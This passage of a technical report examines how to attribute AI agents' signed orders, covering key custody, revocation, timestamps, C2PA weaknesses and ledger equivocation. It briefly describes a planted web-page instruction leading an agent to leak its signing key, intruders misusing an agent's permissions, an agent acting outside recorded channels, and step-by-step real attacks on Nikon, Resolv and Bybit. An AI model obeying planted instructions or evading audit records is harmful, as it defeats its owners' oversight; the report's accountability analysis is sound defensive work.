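But the service receives only digests, and a digest does not show whether the session behind it took place. The truth of the record depends on the observer, which runs on a computer that the author controls. Keita and Homan accept that a tampered operating system could give the observer false readings. They argue that cheating now takes more work, because a researcher who once needed only a text editor must do real computation or tamper with the operating system. That may deter most researchers, but a company with a large contract at stake might think the effort worthwhile.

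### Collusion and actions that nobody else sees

Sello depends on at least one of the services being honest. If a service colludes with the hosting company, it can sign a record of something that never happened, and Alder cannot detect this from the record alone. Figuera proposes comparing the records of different services. A real purchase might leave records with the supplier, the bank and the carrier, so a purchase that only the supplier recorded would look suspicious. This comparison gives grounds for doubt but no proof, and it does not help when an action involves only one service, as an email might.

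With K-Veritas, a dishonest author can succeed by fooling the observer, without an accomplice at the signing service. A corrupt signing service, or anyone who stole its key, could produce a valid signature for any session, real or invented.

An agent can also act without calling any service. If Alder's agent deleted the stock report from Alder's own disk, no service would have anything to sign, and Sello's ledger would look the same as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that selected services issue "heartbeat" records at regular intervals, so that a gap would be a warning sign, but admits that the hosting company could block those too. The outside log in *Hearsay* would record the deletion because it monitors files. K-Veritas would also record it if deletions were among the actions designated at the start, but it has no record of experiments that a researcher runs without the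 observer.

Cross-references can expose some of the gaps. In the system that *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes, every signed message between agents cites the messages that prompted it, and a shared record notes deliveries. If Birch's confirmation cited an order that was absent from the record, an auditor would know that a message was missing. Du and Chen assume that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, so the record would not show an instruction given by telephone.

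Alder and Birch also have to trust the record's new writer. Keita and Homan take seriously the objection that a single signing service would have too much power over which results people believe. They want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard, and they eventually want there to be several signing services. Figuera warns that a ledger's operator could answer a search with only some of the matching records.

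An outside log can also expose confidential information. If it copied all of an agent's traffic, it would contain Alder's prices and Birch's quotes, and whoever kept it could read them. Sello avoids this by encrypting each record for the owner. Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed to decide a claim, and limiting who can see them and for how long.

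## Who could have used the signing key

Birch may have only a token with a valid signature, and no outside log or record from another service. Alder's obvious reply is then that someone stole its key. How believable that is depends on key custody, the arrangements that decide who or what can use a signing key. One company might keep its key in a text file on a shared laptop, and another in a locked hardware module. Birch can't tell from a token how the key was kept, because the signatures look alike.

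| Where the key is | Who can get a signature | What an intruder gains | What Alder can still plausibly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a file or setting that the agent can read | Anyone who can read it, and anyone with a copy | A copy that works on any computer | "Someone copied our key and we never noticed" |
| In a separate signing process | The agent, any other program the process accepts, and the computer's administrators | Signatures while the break-in lasts, and the key itself with administrator rights | "Someone took over the computer" |
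| In a hardware module or secure enclave | Any program that can send it requests | Signatures while the break-in lasts, but no copy | "Someone sent it a false request" |
| In a cloud signing service | Every account on the access list, and anyone who can edit the list | Signatures until somebody removes the access | "Someone used one of our accounts" |
| Split between several parties | Enough of the parties acting together | Nothing useful from one share alone | "Someone deceived or took over enough of us" |

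### Keys that an agent can read

Many programs read their secrets from a plain file or an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Other programs under the same user account can usually read the secrets too, and so can the commands that an agent runs. A stranger who planted an instruction in a web page that the agent reads might therefore get it to send them its signing key. The original key would stay in place, so Alder might not notice the theft.

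People also publish secrets by accident. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 28.65 million new ones publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 1.28 million were for AI services. Another 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and 2,117 of those were valid. Popular MCP setup guides often tell users to put keys in these files.

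Coding agents have added a new way for keys to leak. Anthropic's Claude Code saves the commands its user approves in a settings file in the project's folder, including any passwords they contain. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes how programmers then publish that file with the project. By November 2026, GitGuardian had found 31,088 secrets in these files on GitHub, of which 5,343 were valid when found. Owners are slow to react to leaks. GitGuardian's *What Five Months of the Enterprise Good Samaritan Program Taught Us* reports on 1,588 companies that had leaked credentials. Of the credentials that were valid when found, 62% still worked, and only 35% of the companies that GitGuardian emailed replied.

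Most of these secrets are passwords or access credentials, which cannot sign anything. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) computed the public half of each of 945,560 leaked private keys and searched for it in the Certificate Transparency logs. They found certificates for 42,690 of the keys, 2,622 of which still had a valid certificate in September 2025. Among those 2,622, about a fifth of the keys leaked on GitHub had been public for two years or more. Their owners included 19 governments and a company that runs a certification authority. Many of the keys with no certificate in the logs served purposes that the logs do not cover, and some came from tests or documentation.

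If Alder kept its key in a readable file, an arbitrator could not dismiss Alder's claim that the key was stolen. A company that wanted to be able to disown its orders might even prefer to be careless with its key. Birch therefore has a reason to ask how Alder protects the key before accepting an agent's first order, while Alder still wants the business.

### Credentials that a website holds

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and chat, became popular in January 2026. Each agent proved its identity with an access credential, a long secret string. At the end of that month, the security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the website sent to every visitor. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the key opened the whole database, including the credentials of about 1.5 million agents. Anyone who copied an agent's credential could post and send messages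 as that agent. Visitors could also rewrite existing posts without a credential, and this remained possible for more than an hour after Moltbook's first repair.

While the database was open, any agent's owner could plausibly deny that the agent had written a given post. Signatures would have helped, because a website needs only public keys to check them. A thief who copied the database could not have used it to sign posts. The thief could still have deleted posts or changed their text, but the changed posts would have failed the check.

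Signatures on Moltbook posts would not have shown that an AI wrote them. According to Wiz, Moltbook could not tell an agent from a person running a script, and a person with a signing key can sign as easily as a program can. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, said of the wider problem that "the new internet is actually not verifiable" (Fortune, 2026).

### Keys that sign on request

Alder can keep the signing key away from its agent by giving the key to a separate program. The agent sends the program a token, and the program returns a signature. The software company Grafana Labs (2023) announced a similar change after a security incident. The automated systems that build its software would lose all access to the private key, and only a central signing service would hold it.

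Hardware makes the separation stronger. A hardware security module generates the key internally and has no command for reading it out. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor where a program can run without the rest of the computer reading its memory. An intruder who takes over Alder's harness cannot copy the key out of either one, and can get new signatures only until Alder shuts them out.

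During the break-in, though, the intruder can request any signature that the harness could. The module may require a password or accept requests only from the harness, but an intruder inside the harness meets both conditions. Cryptographers don't count the result as a forgery, because their definition excludes messages the attacker asked to have signed. The proof that Ed25519 is unforgeable therefore doesn't apply if an intruder asks Alder's module to sign an order for 400 units. The intruder can also collect thousands of signed orders in an hour and use them later.

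Alder can program the signing process to refuse some requests, such as orders above $10,000 or more than ten orders a day. These limits would have stopped the $52,000 order, but they would not stop an intruder who ordered $9,000 of parts each morning, because the signing process cannot check whether anybody at Alder wants the parts.

The Nikon Z6III, a camera that signs its photographs to show where they came from, failed in this way in September 2025. The signatures follow C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of images. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken:

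1. Horshack made a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and photographed it with a second Z6III that had signing turned off.
2. Horshack moved the memory card to the camera that had signing turned on.
3. In that camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges two pictures into one, Horshack chose the imported picture as the first exposure.
4. Horshack took the second exposure with the lens cap on, so it came out black and added nothing.

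The camera signed the merged picture, and an online checking tool accepted it. The camera's software had passed a picture of unknown origin to a part that signs whatever it receives, so Horshack did not need to break the cryptography or extract the key. Horshack also wrote a program that converts ordinary image files into Nikon's own format, and got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a jet.

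Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Even honest photographers could no longer rely on the credentials attached to their pictures as evidence. A similar fault in a popular signing module would give every company that used it a plausible reason to deny signing its tokens.

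### What an agent's kernel protects

*InterSAGE*, the protocol in which a kernel holds each agent's key, allows three levels of protection. For testing, the key can be in a file that only one user account may read. Ordinary use calls for the operating system's password store, and high-risk use calls for an enclave. Under *InterSAGE*, at all three levels, an agent can deny a signature only by claiming that someone compromised the kernel.

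Alder has at least four other explanations, and in each of them the kernel works as designed.

- **An intruder controlled the agent's program.** *InterSAGE* assumes that attackers can do this and can make any request they like. The kernel would refuse an action outside the agent's list of permissions, but a purchasing agent has permission to purchase.
- **An administrator copied the key file.** *InterSAGE* states that the key never leaves its protected boundary at any level. A file permission cannot enforce that against the person who runs the computer.
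- **A thief registered another agent in Alder's name.** The registry that issues certificates checks the operator through an ordinary login, such as a Google account. Someone who stole that login might obtain a certificate for a new key. *InterSAGE* treats a stolen login as a limited failure because the software developer's signature would still be genuine, but that signature does not tell Birch whether Alder placed the order.
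- **The registry certified the wrong key.** *InterSAGE* assumes an honest registry whose own key is safe.

The claim is close to true if "the agent" means whatever program was running under that name. In the first explanation, the named program placed the order, though an intruder was directing it. The claim fails if Birch wants to attribute the order to Alder. *InterSAGE* excludes attacks that plant instructions to make an agent misuse its permissions, and attacks that extract a key from hardware. It is a position paper and leaves formal proofs and tests by attackers to later work.

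Its levels of protection are still useful in a dispute, because an arbitrator would have good reason to find it more believable that someone copied a key file than that someone extracted a key from an enclave.

### Cloud signing services

A company can also pay a cloud provider to keep its signing key. Amazon's Key Management Service, for example, signs data for any account that the customer's access policy permits.

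Resolv, a company that issued a digital currency called USR, used Amazon's service for the key that approved new units. One unit of USR was supposed to be worth a dollar. In March 2026 attackers used the key to approve 80 million units, and CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* puts the loss at about $26.8 million. Rekt's *Resolv Labs* retells the company's own account of the break-in:

1. The attackers broke into an unrelated project and found a GitHub credential belonging to a contractor who had worked for Resolv.
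2. They used it to enter Resolv's code repositories, where they added an automated job that collected credentials for Resolv's cloud systems.
3. They explored those systems for several days. The cloud service refused several of their attempts to gain signing rights.
4. They found a role that could edit the key's access policy, and used it to give themselves permission to sign.
5. They deposited about $100,000 and signed an approval for 50 million units, then did the same for another 30 million.

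The attackers got their signatures without copying the key. More people could sign than Resolv's access policy suggested, because anyone who could change the policy could give themselves permission to sign. The program that issued USR checked only for a valid signature and set no limit on the amount. Birch would be making the same mistake if it shipped any quantity requested, as long as the request carried Alder's signature.

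The case also shows that a real theft can leave records that an invented one would lack. Investigators could describe the attackers' failed attempts as well as the successful one, presumably because Resolv's cloud systems had recorded them. If Alder invented a break-in, it would have to explain why its own service showed no unfamiliar accounts, refused requests or policy changes in the days before the order.

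### Keys split between several parties

Alder could make theft harder by sharing control with its bank. Ed25519 suits this because its signatures are built by addition. Alder holds a secret number *s*₁ and the bank holds another, *s*₂. The full secret is *s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, but nobody ever has to compute it, because the public key is *A* = *s*₁*B* + *s*₂*B* and each party can supply its own half. To sign an order *m*:

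1. Alder picks a random number *r*₁ and sends the bank *R*₁ = *r*₁*B*. The bank picks *r*₂ and sends back *R*₂ = *r*₂*B*. Both compute *R* = *R*₁ + *R*₂.
2. Both compute *h* = Hash(*R*, *A*, *m*).
3. Alder computes *S*₁ = *r*₁ + *hs*₁, and the bank computes *S*₂ = *r*₂ + *hs*₂.
4. They add the two results, which gives *S* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) + *h*(*s*₁ + *s*₂).

The pair (*R*, *S*) is an ordinary Ed25519 signature, and Birch checks it in the usual way. A thief with only Alder's share cannot produce one. (Practical versions add further steps, because a dishonest signer could otherwise choose its numbers after seeing the other's.)

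Birch can't tell from the signature whether two parties took part. If Alder generated all of *s* and then divided it, Alder or a thief might have a copy of the undivided key. Birch would need evidence that each party created its share separately. The alternative is to give each party a complete key and require several signatures, so anyone can see which keys approved the order.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required several signatures for transfers but still lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. The attackers had put malicious code into Safe{Wallet}, the software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the software worked normally until Bybit was about to move money out of its offline wallet. The signers then saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers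 control of the wallet. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that, according to the security firm Sygnia, the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had apparently planted the code by taking over a Safe developer's computer.

The Bybit attackers did not need anyone's key. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that requiring several signatures no longer guarantees security if attackers can compromise the signers.

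Extra signers protect Alder only to the extent that each can independently check what it is signing. If the bank reads the order on a screen that Alder's harness controls, an intruder in the harness can deceive both Alder and the bank. The bank could instead use its own software to read the order from the exact bytes it is about to sign, and telephone a manager at Alder about any order above a set amount. Extra checks and signatures take time. Resolv needed several signatures to pause its system and stop the theft of USR, and collecting them took about three hours.

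### One key, several possible signers

Suppose Alder runs ten copies of its purchasing agent, all signing with one key, and changes the model behind them every few months. Tracing Birch's token for 400 units to a running copy, a model, a company or a person would require different evidence in each case.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance of an agent as one running copy of its software and model, together with its own state, memory and history. It proposes giving every copy and sub-agent its own identity, with a verifiable link to the agent it came from. Similarly, in *InterSAGE*, the kernel generates a new key for each sub-agent, and the new certificate cannot grant wider permissions or last longer than the parent's. With separate keys, Alder could tell which of its ten copies had ordered 400 units and stop only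 that one. But if one kernel held all ten keys, an intruder in the kernel could sign as any of the copies.

A key is even weaker evidence of which model wrote the order. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* notes that SPIFFE, a common system for identifying programs, identifies the machine or software package that is running but not the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues propose including a hash of the model in the agent's identity record. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* objects that an operator could register one model and secretly run another, and proposes comparing the agent's measured behaviour with what its owner registered. That comparison might reveal a substitution over hundreds of orders, but it is unlikely to show which model wrote a particular one. If Alder rents its model over the internet and wants to blame the developer for a faulty order, the provider's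 own records would be better evidence.

Sharing the key does little to weaken its link to the company. If all ten copies belong to Alder, the certificate still leads to Alder whichever copy signed. But if a hosting business signs for all its customers with a single key, Birch can trace the order only to the host.

The link to a person is the weakest. *InterSAGE* ties each agent's certificate to a human operator who has logged in, which is evidence of who set up the agent but not of who knew about an order months later. At Moltbook, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and few could have followed everything their agents posted. If Alder needs to know which employee approved an order, the employee has to sign the approval with a separate key that the agent cannot use.

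### Evidence against a claim of theft

An arbitrator who hears that a thief signed the order has to compare two explanations. Each piece of evidence changes the odds between them by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if Alder's harness signed) / P(evidence if a thief signed).

A valid signature is certain whether the harness signed or a thief signed with a copied key, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Evidence about custody of the key can change them. Suppose the arbitrator starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the harness, then sees a cloud provider's log entry showing that the harness requested this signature. If that entry is 50 times as likely when the harness signed as when the thief did, the odds become 200 to 1. The entry can't help rule out an intruder inside the harness, because the intruder's request would have produced the same entry.

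So the evidence has to rule out both copying and misuse of the key. Birch would want proof of where the key came from to rule out copying. Some hardware can sign a statement that it generated a key itself and will not export it. Alder could give Birch that statement when the two companies start trading, and confirm that it made no backup of the key.

Such a statement should come with a complete log of signing requests. The log should record the time of each request, the account that made it and the digest that the key signed, and someone other than Alder should keep it. If the log contains the digest of the order for 400 units, the signature came from the signing service. If the log is complete and has no such entry, someone has either copied the key or bypassed the service, which makes Alder's claim much stronger.

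Misuse of the key is harder to rule out. The arbitrator would need the history of the access policy to see who could request signatures on the day of the order and whether anyone had recently changed the policy. Records of the software running in the harness would also help, as would the model provider's copy of the agent's traffic. Dai and colleagues used such a copy to check their outside log.

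The date of a public leak can support either side. Ferry and colleagues worked out how long keys had been exposed from the dates they first appeared on GitHub. If Alder's key appeared there two days before the order, almost anyone could have signed the order. If it appeared a week after, that leak does not explain the order, though a thief might have stolen the key earlier without publishing it.

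Alder's own conduct is also evidence. A company that believes a thief has its key normally replaces it. When GitHub discovered in May 2026 that attackers had compromised an employee's computer, it replaced the key that signs one of its products while it investigated (GitHub, *Investigation update*, 2026). Replacing a key does not prove that a thief used it. But if Alder kept signing with the same key for months, or accepted delivery on twenty other orders signed that afternoon, it would have trouble explaining why only this order came from a thief.

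Nearly all of these records belong to Alder or to companies that Alder pays, so Birch needs to secure a contractual right to see them before any dispute begins. Suppose it has that right, and the provider's copy shows that the model output a request for 400 units. The signing log shows that one second later the harness requested a signature on the matching order. A thief with a copied key could not have produced those two entries, so Alder would have to argue that someone had interfered with the agent through the harness or the agent's inputs.

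## When the token was signed

Evidence about who could use Alder's key helps only if it covers the day someone signed the order. The signature cannot establish that day, because Ed25519 produces the same signature for the same token at any time, and the signer fills in the token's time field.

### A theft on day 10

Suppose Alder's harness signs the order for 400 units on day 1. A thief copies the signing key on day 10. On day 12 Alder notices the theft and asks its certification authority to revoke the certificate. From then on, Birch's software rejects new orders signed with that key.

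The thief can try to get around the revocation by signing an order on day 11 and writing day 1 in the time field. If Alder regrets its genuine order, it can falsely claim that the theft happened before day 1 and that the thief signed the order. In both cases Birch holds a token with a valid signature and a date of day 1, so it needs an independent record of when the token existed.

| What happened | Date in the token | Date of the ledger entry | What the entry settles |
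|---|---|---|---|
| Alder signed on day 1 and registered at once | Day 1 | Day 1 | The day 10 thief did not sign |
| Alder signed on day 1 and registered late | Day 1 | Day 11 | Not who signed |
| The thief signed on day 11 | Day 1 | Day 11 | Not who signed |
| Alder signed on day 11, unaware of the theft | Day 11 | Day 11 | Not who signed |
| The thief signed on day 13 | Day 1 | Day 13 | Birch had notice of the revocation |

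A ledger entry made on day 1 protects against backdating, because the thief cannot add an entry with that date later. If Birch ships only when it receives a ledger receipt and relies on the entry's date, a false date in the token does not help the thief.

The entry does not disprove Alder's claim that the key was stolen earlier. The standard format for revocation lists has a field for such claims, the invalidity date, which records when the key is known or suspected to have been compromised. This date can be earlier than the revocation. A contract can make the invalidity date irrelevant by binding Alder to every token entered in the ledger before Alder's revocation notice.

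Without such a contract, tokens from days 10 to 12 remain in doubt even if every date is correct, because both Alder's harness and the thief could sign on those days. Birch then has to rely on evidence about custody, such as the log of signing requests.

### Whether the key was good at the time

Roe traces part of the difficulty to the original purpose of revocation, which was to tell someone about to rely on a key, for example to let a user log in, whether the authority still vouches for it. In a dispute, which may come months later, an arbitrator needs to know whether the key was good when Birch relied on it. Finding in March that Alder's certificate has been revoked does not show whether the key was safe on day 1. Authorities may also drop expired certificates from their revocation lists, so Birch should save the list that was current when it accepted the order.

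Roe identifies three delays during which a thief can use a stolen key: before the owner discovers the theft, before the authority issues a new list, and before readers notice the list. Who pays for an order often depends on where it falls among these events, so both companies have a reason to lie about the sequence.

The authority may also want to backdate a revocation, to escape liability for a certificate it issued by mistake. Roe suggests giving revocation to a separate organisation, which would have little to gain from covering up such a mistake. Alder and Birch could also have revocation notices registered in the same ledger as the tokens. Readers could then see whether the token or the revocation came first without relying on anyone's clock.

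Roe considers several ways to narrow the gap:

- **Countersigning and waiting.** Birch has a third party, which Roe calls a notary, countersign Alder's signature with the time. It then waits for a revocation list with a later date, under a rule that each list must include every theft reported before its date. If Birch gets the countersignature on day 11 and the next list names Alder's key, it keeps the parts in its warehouse. Many businesses could not wait that long, and the wait does not help if Alder has yet to notice the theft.
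- **Asking a server about each order.** The server's signed reply confirms that the certificate is valid and includes a hash of the order, so it also serves as a countersignature. Birch has to ask again for every order, because it cannot reuse an old reply.
- **Splitting the key.** Alder holds one part and a revocation server holds the other. Once Alder reports a theft, the server refuses to help sign, and the thief's part becomes useless at once. This works even against a buyer who never reads a revocation list.

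Splitting the key removes the delays after Alder's report, but it doesn't shorten the delay before the report unless the server also checks each order and finds something wrong.

### Timestamps from a third party

A timestamp gives Birch an independent date without a ledger. The usual protocol is RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001.

1. Alder's harness signs the token, then hashes the signature.
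2. It sends the hash to a timestamping authority, an organisation with an accurate clock and its own signing key.
3. The authority signs the hash together with the time and returns the result. It never sees the order.
4. The harness stores this timestamp with the token.

Buchanan (2026) explains in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that the timestamp shows the data existed at or before the stated time, as long as the authority is honest. The hash has to cover Alder's signature, because if it covered only the text of the order, the timestamp would show that someone had written the order by day 1, and a thief could still add the signature on day 11.

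A timestamp gives only the latest possible signing date, so Alder might have signed the token a month earlier. In 1992, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described how to establish the earliest possible date by including something that nobody could have predicted. Here, the token could include the ledger's newest root. If the token contains a root published at 14:04 and the signature has a timestamp of 14:05, someone made the signature within that minute. This also limits an intruder's use of signed orders collected during a break-in. A week later, the roots in those orders would be a week old, and Birch could refuse the orders.

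Signers' own clocks are often accurate. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) examined 187 signed clips from Seedance, an AI video generator. In every clip, the signer's stated time fell between the request and the final check for the result, allowing a minute at each end. The auditors still did not treat that time as a trusted timestamp. Their software used it to choose the date for which it tested the signer's certificate, but they also checked separately that nobody had revoked it. Without a separate check, a thief who writes day 1 in a token chooses the date for which the verifier tests the key.

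An agent that works without a network connection can only get timestamps after it reconnects. If it signs a token on day 1 and reconnects on day 11, even a genuine timestamp will be ten days late, so Birch cannot use it to rule out the thief as the signer.

### Keys that cannot sign for the past

Alder can also use a forward-secure signature scheme, in which the public key stays the same while the private key changes at regular intervals. An attacker who steals the private key in one period cannot forge signatures for any earlier period. The cryptographer Ross Anderson suggested the idea in 1997, and Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner formally defined it in 1999.

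A simple version uses a chain of secret seeds, one for each day:

seed(*j* + 1) = Hash(seed(*j*)).

Each day's signing key comes from that day's seed. Before day 1, Alder computes the year's 365 key pairs, puts the public keys into a Merkle tree, and has the certification authority certify the root. Each token includes the day's public key and an inclusion proof. At midnight, the harness computes the next seed and erases the old one.

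The thief who breaks in on day 10 finds seed 10. The thief can compute seeds 11 and 12 from it, and so sign for those days. Computing seed 9 would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. An order dated day 1 has to pass the check with day 1's public key, so the thief cannot forge one.

This depends on Alder erasing the old seeds. A forgotten backup from day 1 would let a thief sign for any day of the year. The scheme also protects an honest Alder better than it protects Birch. A dishonest Alder could secretly keep seed 1 and use it to backdate a cancellation, or publish the seed and claim anyone could have signed the order. Birch therefore still needs a ledger entry or a timestamp, because these don't depend on whether Alder erased the seeds.

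### Disagreement about time in C2PA

C2PA, the media standard behind the Nikon camera's signatures, combines certificates, revocation and timestamps in one system. Its designers wanted signatures to remain checkable long after the signer's certificate expired. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a verifier with a trusted timestamp can check indefinitely whether the signer's credentials were valid at the time of signing. C2PA's security guidance adds that a revocation can apply to only some of a key's signatures, depending on their timestamps. In Alder's case, the key could be revoked from day 10 and the order from day 1 would stay valid.

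In April 2026, the first independent security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), found that the system did not work this way in practice. It covered versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and several programs that check signed files. The researchers analysed the protocols with formal methods, which use mathematical logic to search for every way an attacker could interfere with an exchange of messages.

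Researchers found that the signer and the verifier could disagree about the trusted time. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. They did this to an image, and the checking program displayed the altered date without a warning.

An honest authority would give the replacement timestamp a later date than the original, so the thief could not use it to backdate an order. But Alder could disown its own order by replacing the timestamp from day 1 with one from day 13, which would make the order appear to have come after the revocation. Birch could answer by producing the original, since the earliest genuine timestamp is what counts. A third party with only the altered copy would not know that the earlier timestamp existed.

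The analysis also found that approved programs accepted certificates known to be compromised. The specification makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. It allows only live queries to the certificate authority and forbids downloadable revocation lists, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists protect privacy better. More than six months after Nikon revoked its certificate, Adobe's checking program still reported a valid signature on an AI-generated image that a Nikon camera had signed. Another approved program reported the signature as invalid, but neither program reported the revocation.

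Genuine files could also fail. An image from a pilot project at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone and version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. The researchers advised against using C2PA as legal evidence for now, but did not fault the underlying cryptography. The weaknesses came from how the specification combined the parts. Designers of action tokens could avoid these two weaknesses by requiring revocation checks and putting a reference to a trusted time inside the signed data.

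A genuine timestamp can mislead if the signature doesn't cover the whole file. In October 2026, Buchanan published a picture of winning lottery numbers with a genuine timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamp authority had worked as intended, but C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the signature.

### When an algorithm breaks

Revocation deals with the theft of one key. If someone finds a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, every key of that type is in effect stolen at once, and anyone can sign as Alder with any date they like. A genuine signature from before the discovery then looks the same as a forgery made after it, so Alder could deny even the old orders it really placed. Birch could hold Alder only to orders with a trustworthy record from before the discovery, when nobody could have forged them.

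Some old signing keys have already been broken. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor it can compute the private key. In March 1999, version 4.51 of the Netscape browser came with the 512-bit public key of E-Certify, a Canadian certification authority that has long since closed. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes recovering the factors on a desktop computer. Anyone who repeats the work can sign a certificate in E-Certify's name and date it 1999, so someone with a genuine certificate from that year would now need other evidence to prove it.

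People are factoring larger RSA keys too, partly with the help of AI. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle graphics processors and that RSA-2048 is still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had also reduced the cost of attacking 1024-bit keys.

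A forger may not need the private key. In September 2026, researchers forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the attack took 1,380 core-years of computing, while factoring such a key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million. The attack needs a signer who answers a very large number of requests, as some systems do when they sign messages without seeing them. Schneier's *New Attack Against RSA* (2026) points out that it works only on signatures without the usual formatting or padding, so ordinary RSA signatures are safe from it. It also notes that the original research dates from 2007. Because a working forgery can come nineteen years after the idea, a company that keeps contracts for decades has to expect new attacks in that time.

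### What the two companies disclosed

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The two companies had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the algorithms. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and rescheduled their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

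The statement does not name the algorithms or say whether the weaknesses help anyone forge signatures. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The missing dates matter because an adjudicator has to know when a break happened to decide whether a signature predates it. If Alder argues that someone used one of these weaknesses to forge its Ed25519 signature in November, Birch cannot use the statement to show that Ed25519 is unaffected or that nobody knew of the weakness by then. The argument is still weak, because Alder has no evidence that Ed25519 is on the list and a forger would have as little to gain from this order as a thief. Alder's argument would be much stronger if someone published a method that worked on Ed25519 and Birch had no record of the order from before the method was published.

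Companies can prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days earlier with Amazon, Apple, Google and four other companies, supports the US government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Signing new orders with ML-DSA, one of those standards, would protect Alder's future tokens but not the ones it has already signed with Ed25519.

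### Renewing old evidence

An old signature needs a new timestamp before the algorithm used to make it fails. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed this in 1992 for signatures and also for timestamps, which are usually signatures themselves and can fail in the same way.

Suppose Birch holds the order, Alder's Ed25519 signature, and a timestamp from 2026 that the authority signed with RSA. In 2027, Birch sends a hash of all three to an authority that uses ML-DSA and receives a second timestamp. In 2035, someone breaks both Ed25519 and RSA. An arbitrator in 2040 can still work backwards:

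1. ML-DSA is unbroken, so the second timestamp is genuine. The order, its signature and the first timestamp all existed in 2027.
2. Nobody could forge an RSA timestamp in 2027, so the first timestamp is genuine too. The order and its signature existed in 2026.
3. Nobody could forge an Ed25519 signature in 2026, so someone with access to Alder's key made it.

Birch can extend the chain as often as it likes, as long as it adds each new timestamp before anyone can forge the previous one. A renewal in 2036 would have been useless, because by then someone could have forged the order, the signature and the first timestamp just a day before the renewal.

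RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out a format for such chains and distinguishes two kinds of renewal. If only the timestamp's signature algorithm is ageing, Birch gets a new timestamp over the old one and does not need the order itself. If the hash function is ageing, a new timestamp over the old digest is not enough, since someone might find a different order with the same digest. Birch has to hash the original again with a stronger function:

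new digest = Hash′(Hash′(order and signature) ‖ Hash′(earlier timestamps)),

where Hash′ is the stronger function. A ledger that stores only hashes cannot do this for Birch, because it does not have the order. Birch must keep the original bytes, along with the certificates and revocation lists that an arbitrator would need to check each old timestamp.

Renewal is cheap because a company can put a million tokens into one Merkle tree and buy a single timestamp for the root. But someone has to remember to do it, and Alder has little reason to preserve evidence of its own debt, so the work falls to Birch or the ledger's operator.

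Renewal also requires some warning that an algorithm is failing, and there is none if whoever finds the weakness keeps it secret. Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found in July with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in production. Birch can reduce the risk by getting two timestamps at once from authorities whose algorithms depend on different mathematics, so that if one algorithm failed without warning, the other timestamp would still be valid.

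## Whether all readers see the same ledger, and for how long

Birch's ledger entry establishes the date of the order only if the operator has kept a single history. A dishonest operator can keep two histories and show each to a different reader, which cryptographers call equivocation.

### Two readers, two histories

Suppose Alder regrets the order and pays the operator to hide it from an auditor. After the third token, *t*2, the operator keeps two versions of the ledger:

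```
Shown to Birch:        t0  t1  t2  t3  t4  t5  t6  t7    root A
Shown to the auditor:  t0  t1  t2  t4  t5  t6  t7        root B
```

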